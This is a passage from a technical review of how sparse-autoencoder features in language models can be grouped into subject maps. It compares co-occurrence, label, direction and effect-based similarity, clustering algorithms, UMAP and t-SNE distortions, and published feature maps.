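Their paper is about matching features from separately trained dictionaries, but the formula works just as well within a single dictionary. It doesn't correct for chance, so generic features score higher than they do with phi. If every activation in the invented example had strength 1, the two pairs would score 0.45 and 0.37.

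Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that this measure and the decoder cosine can differ completely, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Two features can have identical decoder directions but never be active on the same input, or have orthogonal directions but always be active together. Absorption and splitting can both make the two measures differ. For example, if a broad feature splits into two features that have the same decoder direction but are active on different tokens, their decoder cosine is 1 and their $r_{ij}$ is 0.

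### How long a block should be

A block can be a single token, a few hundred tokens or a whole document. In the sentence "An electric current in the coil produces a magnetic field," the "electric current" feature is active near the start and the "magnetic field" feature at the end, so they co-occur in the sentence but not on any token.

Counting by token instead of by block can remove the connection altogether. Suppose each of the 1,000 blocks in the example is 256 tokens long, and each physics feature is active on three tokens in every block where it appears, but the two are never active on the same token. "Magnetic field" is then active on 300 of the 256,000 tokens and "electric current" on 240. Their Jaccard similarity falls from 0.29 to 0, and phi from 0.39 to about −0.001.

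Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) studied which features are active on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, they used seven dictionaries, with widths from 768 to 49,152, and counted a feature as active only if its activation was above 1.5. Since a few features were active on very many tokens, they weighted the connection between each pair by Jaccard similarity instead of the raw co-occurrence count.

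This produced a network with a huge number of weak connections. They searched for a cut-off that would leave no more than 200 features in the largest connected group, and deleted all weaker connections. This left many features with no connections. In Gemma 2 2B, the marker at the start of each text had created so many strong connections that the search gave a very high cut-off, so they excluded such markers from the counts. Because of the 200-feature limit, a subject with thousands of features could only appear split into smaller clusters.

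The resulting groups were small, and each was tied to a word or a format. One cluster in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central feature is active in every case, and others are active for particular amounts, such as "one of", "some of" or "all of". Intermediate amounts activate a mixture of these features. In "many of", the "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature, and in "almost all of" the reverse is true. Another cluster in the same layer separates possessives by whether the owner is a named person, a generic person or an object.

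Another cluster, from GPT-2 Small, had a feature for each day of the week plus an eighth that looked like a duplicate of "Tuesday". Viewing all eight together showed that the extra feature indicated a token with no space in front of it. A second GPT-2 Small cluster, of five features, was active inside web addresses and seemed to track how far along the address a character was.

The researchers picked many of these examples by looking through clusters for ones they could interpret, which they found harder in Gemma than in GPT-2. The examples show what single-token clusters can be, but not how many are this easy to interpret, and none of them corresponds to a field of knowledge.

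Single-token counts can also fail to group features that clearly belong together. A cluster in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but leaves out "one". The dictionary has a feature for "one", and its direction was closer than any other feature's to a direction the researchers had trained to detect number words. But it rarely co-occurred with the other number-word features, and the researchers suspect feature absorption. The months cluster in GPT-2 Small also leaves out May.

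Co-occurrence also became rarer as the dictionaries got wider. This is partly because the number of active features per token levelled off at around 30 in GPT-2 Small, so any given pair in a wider dictionary has fewer chances to co-occur. But Clarke and colleagues also compared each pair's co-occurrence with the rate expected if the two features were independent. Many pairs co-occurred less than expected. Some co-occurred more, but these became less common in wider dictionaries. The clusters shrank too. The researchers suggest that a small dictionary has to combine a feature for "red" with one for "circle", while a large one can have a single feature for "red circle". If that's right, some single-token clusters reflect the size of the dictionary and would disappear in a wider one.

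Longer blocks bring together features that share only the topic of the text. Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens for this reason, with 50,000 documents and a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They found a group of features for code and mathematics with all five of their measures. They then tested whether the features in such groups also have similar decoder directions.

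*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) goes further and counts over whole text samples. It uses normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one feature is active reduces uncertainty about whether the other is. It kept only the top 1% of pairs and discarded groups of fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters. Two common features that never appear together can also score high, because mutual information doesn't distinguish positive from negative association.

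A very long block, such as a whole document, may move from physics to funding and then to a list of references. A generic feature may also be active in every block, which leaves phi undefined because its formula divides by zero. Phi on long blocks also reflects genre, since features for citations and section headings will be active alongside features for the papers' subjects. For a map of subjects, blocks of a few hundred tokens seem a reasonable place to start, and repeating the count with shorter and longer blocks would show which clusters depend on block length.

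Another way to compare features is by the words around their activations. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) represents each feature as a network of the tokens that appear near its strong activations, and compares the networks. In a small trial on GPT-2 Small, this method found groups for punctuation, scripts and code templates, which clustering by decoder cosine had missed. These groups reflect format rather than subject, so the method may be more useful for finding features to remove from a subject map than for making the map.

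### Labels

Researchers compare labels by embedding them as vectors, as in OpenAI's neuron study, and taking the cosine similarity. "References to magnets" and "mentions of electric motors" should have similar vectors even though they share no important word. A cluster is then a set of features with similar labels, which is the closest of the four options to how people divide up knowledge.

Comparing features by their labels is also the method furthest from the model. A wrong label puts a feature in the wrong place, and a vague one such as "technical terms" could put it almost anywhere. Checking the clusters by rereading the same labels will confirm them almost automatically.

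*SAEExplainer* (2026) measures one such fault, an explainer giving nearly the same label to very different features. It takes the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar decoder directions and finds the share that are also in the top 10% for label similarity. If labels were unrelated to directions, this share would be about 10%. *SAEExplainer* treats a low share as good, but not every pair it counts is an error. A feature for the names of acids and one for laboratory safety rules might have unrelated directions but both belong under chemistry, and grouping such features is the main reason to use labels.

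In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to examine how well feature labels and directions agree, using a tool called SAE Semantic Explorer. They took about 65,000 features from each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, along with their labels on Neuronpedia. A user loads a list of concepts sorted into categories, and the tool finds features whose labels have an embedding similarity above 0.5 with a concept.

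It then displays the features by direction in two ways, with a UMAP picture and with a method called ball mapper. Ball mapper covers the high-dimensional space with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a dot, and connects two dots if their balls share a feature. Unlike UMAP, it doesn't fit all the distances onto a plane, which can distort them. In one example, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the full space but were not close together in the UMAP picture.

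Yan and colleagues tried two lists of concepts. The first had 1,448 everyday ones in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in early layers and more clearly separated in later ones. The second list, compiled with a language model's help, had 1,683 concepts from eight academic disciplines. These features stayed relatively close together in every layer. The researchers think this is because academic fields are abstract and separate less easily. They also found a chain of overlapping balls that ran from computer science to mathematics, which fits the idea that related fields blend into each other.

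The result is discouraging for subject maps based on directions, but it is only a visual impression, since the study gives no correlation between cosine similarity and similarity of meaning. The search by label also returns some wrong features. A search for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News, with a feature about wolves as the nearest neighbour. Yan and colleagues present this as a semantic relationship that persists across layers, but Fox News has little to do with wolves apart from its name. Some of the mixing between disciplines might come from such retrieval errors.

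### Effects on later layers and on the output

Two features have similar effects if removing one changes the rest of the model's computation in a similar way to removing the other. Clustering features by their effects would come closest to showing which ones the model uses for the same purpose.

The simplest method is to remove a feature's contribution $f_i \mathbf{d}_i$ from the activations and record the change in the output, usually the logits, which are the scores the model gives to every possible next token. Doing this for two features over many inputs gives two sets of changes, and their cosine similarity measures how alike the effects are. Suvorikova and colleagues show what this number consists of when the rest of the model behaves like a fixed matrix $\mathbf{J}$ that converts a small change in the activations into a change in the output:

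$$\text{effect similarity} = r_{ij} \times \cos(\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The effect similarity of two features is their co-activation, $r_{ij}$, multiplied by the cosine of their directions after conversion. If $r_{ij}$ is 0.3 and the cosine is 0.9, the effect similarity is 0.27. The conversion can change the angles, so two directions at right angles in the activations may have identical effects. In a real model, $\mathbf{J}$ differs from one input to the next, so the formula is only an approximation.

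The formula also poses a problem for subject maps, because two features that are never active on the same token have an effect similarity of zero, even if both make the word "voltage" more likely. Using only the second factor would group features by what they promote, wherever they are active.

Decoder cosine is a poor substitute for measuring effects when finding which features feed into which. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied neighbouring layers of Pythia-160M, a small research model. They looked for triples in which a feature already in the residual stream and a feature written by the next layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) together predicted a third feature in the residual stream just afterwards. They then removed the MLP feature and measured how much the third one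 changed.

Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect, meaning a change of at least two standard deviations in the third feature. In 88.0% of these strong triples, neither of the first two features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the third. At a threshold of 0.4, the figure was still 62.1%. Strong effects were more common when similarity was high, occurring in 70.2% of the triples where the MLP feature and the third feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

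The results are preliminary, and the effect was weaker in a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, where 53.6% of strong triples were below 0.7 on both measures. The study also compares features in different dictionaries, whereas a subject map usually compares features in the same one. Still, the results are a good reason not to read a map of directions as a diagram of how the model computes.

An effect-based map would be easiest to make if every feature had one typical effect, which could serve as its position. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether features do, using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each, one ReLU, one TopK and one Matryoshka. For each feature, they took up to 64 prompts on which it was active. On each prompt, they ran the rest of the model from the dictionary's reconstruction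 twice, with and without the feature, and subtracted the logits. Starting both runs from the reconstruction kept its errors out of the comparison. They then checked whether the changes in logits pointed in the same direction across prompts.

They selected features from two kinds of task. For the factual task, naming the country a city is in, they searched for features that could change the answer from, say, France to Japan without changing other facts about the city, such as its language. The other tasks depended on information in the prompt: copying a word that had followed the same random words earlier, looking up a label, completing a made-up rule, and translating a word (which also needs stored knowledge). For these they chose features that were active on at least 90% of the examples.

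Only 25 of the 10,632 country features with enough data pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Effects were confined to a few dimensions for 14% of features in the ReLU dictionary, 36% in TopK and 30% in Matryoshka. Most of the rest had no clear pattern. The prompt-dependent tasks yielded 239 selected features, counting a feature once for each task it was selected for. The method could not assign any shape to the effects in 159 of these cases, and the effects were diffuse in 74 of the other 80.

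These diffuse features did matter. Removing the nine TopK features selected for the label task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets of similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

Grouping features by effect therefore differs from grouping them by meaning in two ways. A feature for France has one meaning, but removing it might make another country more likely in one prompt and a different language more likely in the next. Conversely, the copying features do a similar job in tasks with no subject matter in common, so they don't fit naturally on a map of subjects, even if their labels mention one. Several of the same features recur across these tasks. In the TopK dictionary, the sets for copying and for label lookup had a Jaccard similarity of 0.40, while none of the features from the prompt-dependent tasks was also a country feature.

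Hoang and colleagues did not cluster features by their effects, so the study doesn't show what such a map would look like. Their selection rule also made diffuse effects likely for the copying features, because a feature that is active whatever word the model has to copy is unlikely to favour the same word every time. The country features are better evidence against summarising each feature by a single effect, but they come from only one layer of one small model.

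Measuring effects also takes a lot of computation. Removing each of 65,536 features in turn on 64 prompts would take about 4.2 million runs through the remaining layers, while a single matrix multiplication gives all the decoder cosines. It takes less computation to build the map from directions or co-occurrence and test effects only for the clusters that matter most.

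## Grouping the features into subjects

Once every pair of features has a similarity score, an algorithm can sort the features into groups, and a person or a language model can name the groups after subjects. Another method is to write the list of subjects first and then assign each feature to the subjects it fits. An algorithm may find groups that cut across the fields people recognise, which is informative but makes the groups hard to name. A fixed list gives recognisable subjects, but the resulting map will have a physics section even if the physics features don't resemble each other.

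### K-means and spectral clustering

K-means is the simplest of the common algorithms. It needs a position for each feature, such as its decoder direction or its embedded label, and a number of groups, $K$:

1. Choose $K$ starting points as centres.
2. Assign each feature to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its features.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

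Each round reduces the total squared distance between the features and their centres:

$$\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{m}_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the position of feature $i$, $c(i)$ is its cluster and $\mathbf{m}_{c(i)}$ is the centre of that cluster. The method works best when groups are compact and similar in size. Otherwise, it tends to split a large subject such as programming into several clusters and merge small subjects into one cluster. The result also depends on the starting points, so people run it several times.

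Researchers usually choose $K$ by trying several values and comparing a score such as the silhouette, which is high when features are much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest. The best $K$ also depends on how broad the groups should be. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged the 3,072 features of their dictionaries into anywhere from 50 to 500 topics. They trained these dictionaries on document embeddings instead of a language model's internal activations. For each feature, they averaged the embeddings of the words it tends to occur with, then ran k-means on the averages.

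In a test of the topics, a language model saw five words from one topic and one from another, and had to pick the word that didn't belong. It was right 54% of the time with 50 topics and 40% with 500, compared with 17% for guessing. The topics came from news, reviews and tweets, so the result doesn't show how well k-means would separate scientific fields.

A variant called k-subspace clustering replaces each centre with a low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to all the decoder directions in a dictionary, with 512 and then 768 clusters, to find groups of features that might jointly encode one variable. Such groups would usually be much narrower than a subject.

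Spectral clustering needs only the similarities, which suits co-occurrence measures such as phi. It treats the features as a network with a link between each pair, weighted by similarity, and looks for places to cut the network where the links are weak. If $\mathbf{S}$ is the table of similarities, with negative values set to zero, and $\mathbf{G}$ is a diagonal matrix holding each feature's total similarity to all the others, the algorithm computes

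$$\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{I} - \mathbf{G}^{-1/2}\, \mathbf{S}\, \mathbf{G}^{-1/2}$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. It takes the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{L}$ with the $K$ smallest eigenvalues, uses them as new coordinates for the features, and normally finishes with k-means. In these coordinates, features joined by many strong links lie close together, even if they form a long chain that k-means would have cut in the original space.

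If the network consists of completely separate pieces, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces. Real networks seldom divide so completely, so people look for a jump in the eigenvalues and set $K$ to the number of eigenvalues below it. The full table takes about 1 gigabyte of memory for 16,384 features and 4 terabytes for a million, so for large dictionaries it is more practical to keep only each feature's strongest links.

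### HDBSCAN and the features it leaves out

K-means and spectral clustering assign every feature to a group, even features that don't belong to a subject, such as those for closing brackets. HDBSCAN, which Anthropic used for its 2023 map, groups the features in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned, as noise.

It first measures how crowded each feature's surroundings are. A feature's core distance is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k$ often around 5 or 10. The algorithm then replaces the distance between two features with the largest of three numbers:

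$$\max\big(\text{core}(i),\ \text{core}(j),\ \text{dist}(i,j)\big)$$

HDBSCAN first increases the distance between isolated features and all the others. It then connects all pairs closer than a cut-off distance and gradually lowers the cut-off, so that the network breaks into pieces. If a piece has fewer features than a minimum set by the user, the algorithm treats them as having dropped out of the larger group. Pieces that survive over a long range of cut-offs become the clusters, so the user doesn't have to set the number of clusters in advance.

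The method assumes that groups are dense regions separated by sparser space, which may not hold for decoder directions. The "short" feature and the "starts with S" direction have a cosine similarity of 0.12, so as unit vectors they are 1.33 apart, only 6% closer than two unit vectors at right angles, which are 1.41 apart. If the features of a subject are this weakly similar, they are unlikely to form a dense region.

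Lim, Tantia and Sinem (2024), in *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, ran HDBSCAN on the decoder directions of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The algorithm placed less than 10% of the features in clusters in every layer of Gemma and about 35% in the best layer of GPT-2 Small, and classed the rest as noise.

The clusters it found were easy to interpret. One had 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern". Another had five features for different uses of the word "side", and a third had days of the week plus "yesterday". Lim and colleagues described no cluster for a scientific field. Their title is accurate for small families of related words, but a subject map that leaves out nine in ten features can't show how the dictionary divides among subjects.

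### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering produces groups within groups. The common version starts with each feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at a chosen height gives the clusters. A high cut might give "science", a lower one "physics", and an even lower one "optics". The same tree can therefore be used for maps at several levels of detail, as long as the subjects nest.

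The tree depends on how the algorithm measures the similarity of two groups. Single linkage uses the most similar pair of features, one from each group. Suppose "Fourier transform" (a method for splitting a signal into frequencies) is in a signal-processing group and "integrals" is in a mathematics group. These two features have a similarity of 0.45, while every other pair across the two groups has a similarity of 0.05. Single linkage would merge the groups at 0.45. Average linkage uses the mean over all pairs across the groups, so it would merge them at a much lower similarity.

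*Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* applies the idea to features active on the same documents, and finds families of related concepts arranged in hierarchies. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) organises the features of a single field at several levels.

These algorithms don't name the groups, so researchers usually show a language model the labels of some of a group's members and ask for a heading. The model may well return "chemistry" for a cluster of 60 chemistry features and 40 cooking features, especially if the examples shown are the ones nearest the centre.

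### Starting from a list of subjects

A language model can also sort the features. It uses each feature's label to pick from a fixed list of subjects, so wrong labels cause errors here too. The list should include "none of these", since many features are about grammar or formatting. The prompt can allow several answers, so that a feature labeled "Fourier transform" goes under signal processing, mathematics and physics.

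A method that takes less computation is to embed the labels and the subject names, then assign each feature to every subject whose name is similar enough to its label. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) did this for the Pythia models, using MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, to find out when subject features appear during training, in which layers, and at what model size.

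The study used an unusually small dictionary of 512 features and allowed only one to be active at a time. A language model labelled the features, and the study tested how well each label predicted when its feature was active. It kept features with an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). It then matched these to nine broad subjects, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 between label and subject name.

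| Subject | Label of a matching feature | Similarity to subject name | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Newton's Laws Applications | 0.513 | 1.00 |
| Chemistry | Paper-related Chemistry | 0.491 | 1.00 |
| Chemistry | Iron and Silver Chemistry | 0.406 | 1.00 |
| Biology | Natural Phenomena and Processes | 0.377 | 0.91 |

According to *The Birth of Knowledge*, subject features appear only after a certain amount of training and above a certain model size. Some features also fade after the early layers and return in later layers, which is unexpected if each layer only builds on the last.

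Some matches are less clear than others. "Natural Phenomena and Processes" could just as well go under physics, and the same feature sometimes appears in the lists for several subjects. The F1 score doesn't resolve these cases because it measures how well the label describes the feature, not whether the feature belongs to the subject. The counts also depend on the two cut-offs, so a subject might seem to emerge during training partly because its labels became easier to write.

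The small dictionary is another limitation. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) deliberately used dictionaries of 5 to 50 features and described the result as effectively a clustering method. A 512-feature dictionary with one active feature at a time is similar, because it sorts each activation vector into one of 512 bins, even when the vector reflects both mathematics and physics.

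Embeddings of scientific text may also work better in some fields than others. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) compared text embeddings with communities of papers that cite each other, and found the best agreement in computer science and physics and the worst in biomedicine, chemistry and biology. Those last three fields had the most distinctive vocabulary. In biomedicine, 22% of the weighted words belonged to a single research community, against 6% in physics. The proposed explanation is that embeddings capture combinations of concepts better than differences between named things, such as two cancer drugs. This explanation was proposed after the results were known and rests on only eight fields, but it is a reason to be careful with fine divisions in a chemistry or biology map built from labels.

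Labels are unnecessary if text of known subject can be run through the model. In an invented example, a "Fourier transform" feature is active in 6% of the blocks of signal-processing text, 4% of mathematics, 2% of physics, 0.1% of chemistry and 0.2% of general text. A rule that assigns a feature to every subject where it is at least ten times as common as in general text would put this one under signal processing, mathematics and physics. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and a higher one would exclude physics.

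*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scored features in a similar way. It spliced together passages from different MMLU subjects and gave each feature a high score for a subject if it consistently activated more strongly in that subject than in the others. It then ranked features for predicting a token's subject by taking the highest-scoring features for each of five subjects in turn.

Assigning features this way avoids relying on their labels, but it can confuse a subject with the way people write about it. If all the physics text comes from exams and all the history text from encyclopedias, features for exam wording will count as physics. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) found this kind of mixture when it clustered mathematics problems by the features active on them. Only 11% of the problems belonged to the most common topic in their cluster. The match between clusters and topics scored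 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Some clusters favoured a topic such as group theory or integration, but clusters also differed in problem format, solution length and difficulty. The study grouped problems instead of features, and branches of mathematics are probably harder to separate than whole subjects, so the result for physics and chemistry could be much better.

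### Features that belong to several subjects

The clustering algorithms above assign each feature to at most one group. If a "Fourier transform" feature has a similarity of 0.42 to the centre of a signal-processing cluster and 0.41 to the centre of a mathematics cluster, k-means assigns it to signal processing, and a count of mathematics features omits it. A slightly different run could reverse the assignment. HDBSCAN might class the feature as noise because it lies between two dense regions. A map with one subject per feature therefore gives the worst representation of the most connected concepts in science, such as energy, probability and equilibrium.

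Topic models, which were developed to study collections of documents, allow partial membership. The best known is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. LDA assumes that each word in a document was produced by drawing a topic at random from the document's mixture and then a word at random from that topic's list. Fitting the model means finding the mixtures and lists that make the observed words most likely. A word can have a high probability in several topics, so it can belong partly to each.

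In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) adapted topic models to use sparse-autoencoder features instead of words. They started with a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B and had a language model remove those irrelevant to topics, such as features for grammar. For each document, they counted the tokens on which each feature's activation was in the top fifth of its non-zero values. They then ran LDA on these counts instead of word counts, and adapted two other topic models in the same way.

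A fitted model gives the probability $\beta_{k,i}$ of feature $i$ in topic $k$. For a subject map, the useful number is the reverse, the share of a feature's activity that comes from each topic:

$$P(\text{topic } k \mid \text{feature } i) = \frac{\beta_{k,i}\, P(k)}{\sum_{m} \beta_{m,i}\, P(m)}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of all counts that come from topic $k$. Suppose the signal-processing topic supplies 10% of the counts, and mathematics and physics 20% each. If "Fourier transform" has probabilities of 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001 in these three topics and zero elsewhere, multiplying each probability by its topic's share gives 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.0002. The feature is then 40% signal processing, 40% mathematics and 20% physics.

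These percentages depend on the documents. If signal processing supplied 20% of the counts and some unrelated topic supplied correspondingly fewer, the same feature would be 57% signal processing, even though the language model and the dictionary hadn't changed. Setting every $P(k)$ to the same value would make maps from different collections easier to compare.

Zheng and colleagues fitted 50 or 100 topics to each of eight collections, including Wikipedia articles, summaries of US bills, newsgroup posts and poems. GPT-4.1 compared topic models in pairs, choosing the one whose topics better described a document. The feature-based versions scored higher than their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons. On two of the collections, its ranking of the models agreed well with one from 68 human participants. Word-based models sometimes scored higher on standard measures of topic coherence.

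The advantage was largest on short or abstract texts such as poems and stories. On the Wikipedia articles and the bills, more than 70% of the feature-based LDA topics closely matched a topic that ordinary LDA found from the words alone. Technical texts may be more like these articles and bills than like poetry. If so, many of the groups in a map of technical subjects could come from the documents and would appear even without looking inside the model.

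Girrbach and Akata prove that, under certain assumptions, training a sparse autoencoder is the same as fitting a topic model to continuous vectors, with each feature as a small topic. On this view, features are themes that combine to describe a text, and not necessarily a means of controlling the model. They use k-means to assign each feature to a single larger topic, though a document can contain many topics.

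### Drawing the map with t-SNE and UMAP

A picture needs two coordinates per feature, and two methods supply nearly all of them. t-SNE starts by turning distances into probabilities of being neighbours. For feature $i$, the probability of choosing $j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The algorithm adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ for each feature so that all features have roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It computes similar probabilities for points on the plane and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible.

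UMAP links each feature to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, 15 by default, with stronger links for closer ones. It then arranges the points on the plane by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart.

Both methods are designed to preserve neighbourhoods. With 16,384 features and 15 neighbours each, UMAP does not directly use the distances between most pairs, so the width of a gap between two islands means very little. An island's size is also unreliable, because both methods adjust their scale to the local density, so a tight group can take up as much room as a loose one. *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the method, warns that the axes have no specific meaning and that the method may not be the best choice when the overall structure matters most.

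UMAP can also show gaps between groups that are not separate in the original data. It placed handwritten 1s far from 4s and 7s, although *EmbedOR* (2025) found that these digits are often similar and easily confused. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows a UMAP picture in which one class appears as two separate groups. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) attributes such errors to the lack of a continuous mapping from the original space to the plane, which allows nearby points to land far apart.

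Decoder directions are especially prone to this problem because many of them are almost equally far apart. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) tested 200 points at exactly equal distances from each other and found that both t-SNE and UMAP produced very different pictures after tiny changes to the points' positions. Real dictionaries have more structure because some features have close neighbours, but a feature without close neighbours could end up almost anywhere in the picture.

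It is therefore safer to cluster the features in the original space and use the picture only to display the result. Many pipelines instead reduce the dimensions first and then cluster. To compare concepts in language and vision models, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) embedded words from feature descriptions, reduced the embeddings with UMAP and then ran HDBSCAN. This order can turn a false gap into a boundary between clusters. One of the topic models by Zheng and colleagues uses the same order to cluster documents.

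*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) compared both orders on activations from a neural network that decodes radio signals. Using UMAP first gave more compact clusters, but they matched the physical properties of the radio channel less closely.

People reduce dimensions first because clustering the full vectors often works badly, as the 90% noise rate in Gemma shows. A compromise is to reduce to ten or more dimensions instead of two, cluster there, and check that the members of each cluster are also close in the original space. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) aims to draw the data with less distortion of distances by clustering it first, laying out each cluster separately, and then positioning the clusters relative to each other.

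t-SNE may also have widened the gaps between chemistry and other fields in the plot by Koriagin and colleagues, so the distances between the original vectors would be a better test of how separate the fields are.

### What published maps contain

Three interactive maps cover whole dictionaries. Hussein and colleagues on Google's PAIR team built one. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published another in 2024, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents the third, Concept Explorer. The table compares all three with the HDBSCAN clusters.

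| Source | Model and features | How it forms groups | Scientific or technical groups described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussein and colleagues | Gemma, 16,384 features | Hierarchical clustering, named by a language model | Programming and code |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B, an intermediate layer | Clusters picked out by eye on a UMAP picture | Biomedicine, physics, programming |
| Marcílio-Jr and Eler | SmolLM2, 36,864 features | Label embeddings and a layered form of UMAP, named by hand | Programming |
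| Lim and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B | HDBSCAN on decoder directions | None |

The PAIR map lets a reader search for a feature or hover over a point to see its label. The accompanying text doesn't specify whether the layout is based on similarity between feature directions or between labels, so it is hard to tell what closeness on the map means. The text also gives no count of features per subject.

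Goodfire found several clusters each for physics and programming, and one for biomedical knowledge. Other clusters covered cognitive biases, the sounds and spellings of words, and types of names. The company was surprised by this range because it had trained the dictionary only on chat data from the internet. It presented the clusters as interesting examples, so we can't use the map to work out what share of the features is scientific. It had also removed about 3.5% of the features, some because they were never active and others because it judged their content harmful. Goodfire withdrew the public demo in February 2026.

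Features for formatting markers and for repeated chat text, such as the model's training cutoff date, appeared as points isolated from the main mass. One explanation Goodfire offers is that activations on special markers are very large, so their features might also have large vectors. The features would then look isolated because of their vectors' length, not their direction, and scaling all the vectors to length 1 would return them to the main mass. The other explanation is that the model and the dictionary had memorised text that occurs in every chat.

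A plot with tens of thousands of points is cluttered, so Concept Explorer first shows a small set of landmark features, each representing a neighbourhood. A user can open a landmark to see the features in that neighbourhood. Marcílio-Jr and Eler tried the tool on a dictionary for layer 27 of SmolLM2, a very small open model. GPT-5 mini labelled each feature using the 16 texts that activated that feature most, and the tool grouped the features by the embeddings of their labels.

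The groups described are punctuation, section boundaries, markers, and a mixture of programming, symbols and emojis. None covers physics, chemistry or biology. The features closest to science are those for list items in medical texts, which belong to the section boundaries group.

The labelling prompt is part of the cause, because it marked the active token in each text with double angle brackets, and GPT-5 mini often described the brackets instead of the token. Many features in the "markers" group have labels about words in double angle brackets, whatever the words mean. The examples for one of them include the "22" in Avogadro's number, a constant from chemistry, but GPT-5 mini labelled the feature a formatting detector. An unknown number of scientific features may be in this group for the same reason.

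## Checking cluster members against their individual labels

A cluster should be called "chemistry" if most of its members are about chemistry and few chemistry features lie elsewhere in the dictionary. The quickest way to check is to read the members' labels, but labels are only hypotheses, so the first step is to determine how reliable individual labels are.

### How researchers score a label

In the standard test of a label, a second language model, called the scorer, reads the label and some text and predicts where the feature is active. Researchers compare these predictions with the recorded activations. OpenAI's neuron study introduced a version called simulation, in which the scorer predicts an activation for every token and the score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activations.

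Simulation takes a lot of computation, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adds tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out those on which the feature should be active. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the label.

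They ran these tests on more than 500 features, with 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, the median label had an accuracy of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 on both for labels assigned at random. The middle half of the labels ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 on detection.

These labels came from Llama 3.1 70B, which is now an old model. A better labeller may not help much, because labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher and labels written by a person scored about the same. Some of the error probably comes from features that no short description fits.

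People also rated how well 81 of the labels matched the text. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The correlation was only 0.32 for the test that takes the least compute, which compares embeddings of the label and the passages.

A label's fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely. One feature's label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right tokens when they were marked, but couldn't tell from the label which passages contained them. Detection is more useful for a subject map because it tests the label against a whole passage, which has a subject even when a single token in it doesn't.

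Researchers can also run the test in reverse by writing new text from the label, an approach that *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes as a complement to prediction. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This is a lenient test, since a label such as "science" could pass it for a feature that is active only on acids.

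### When a high score means little

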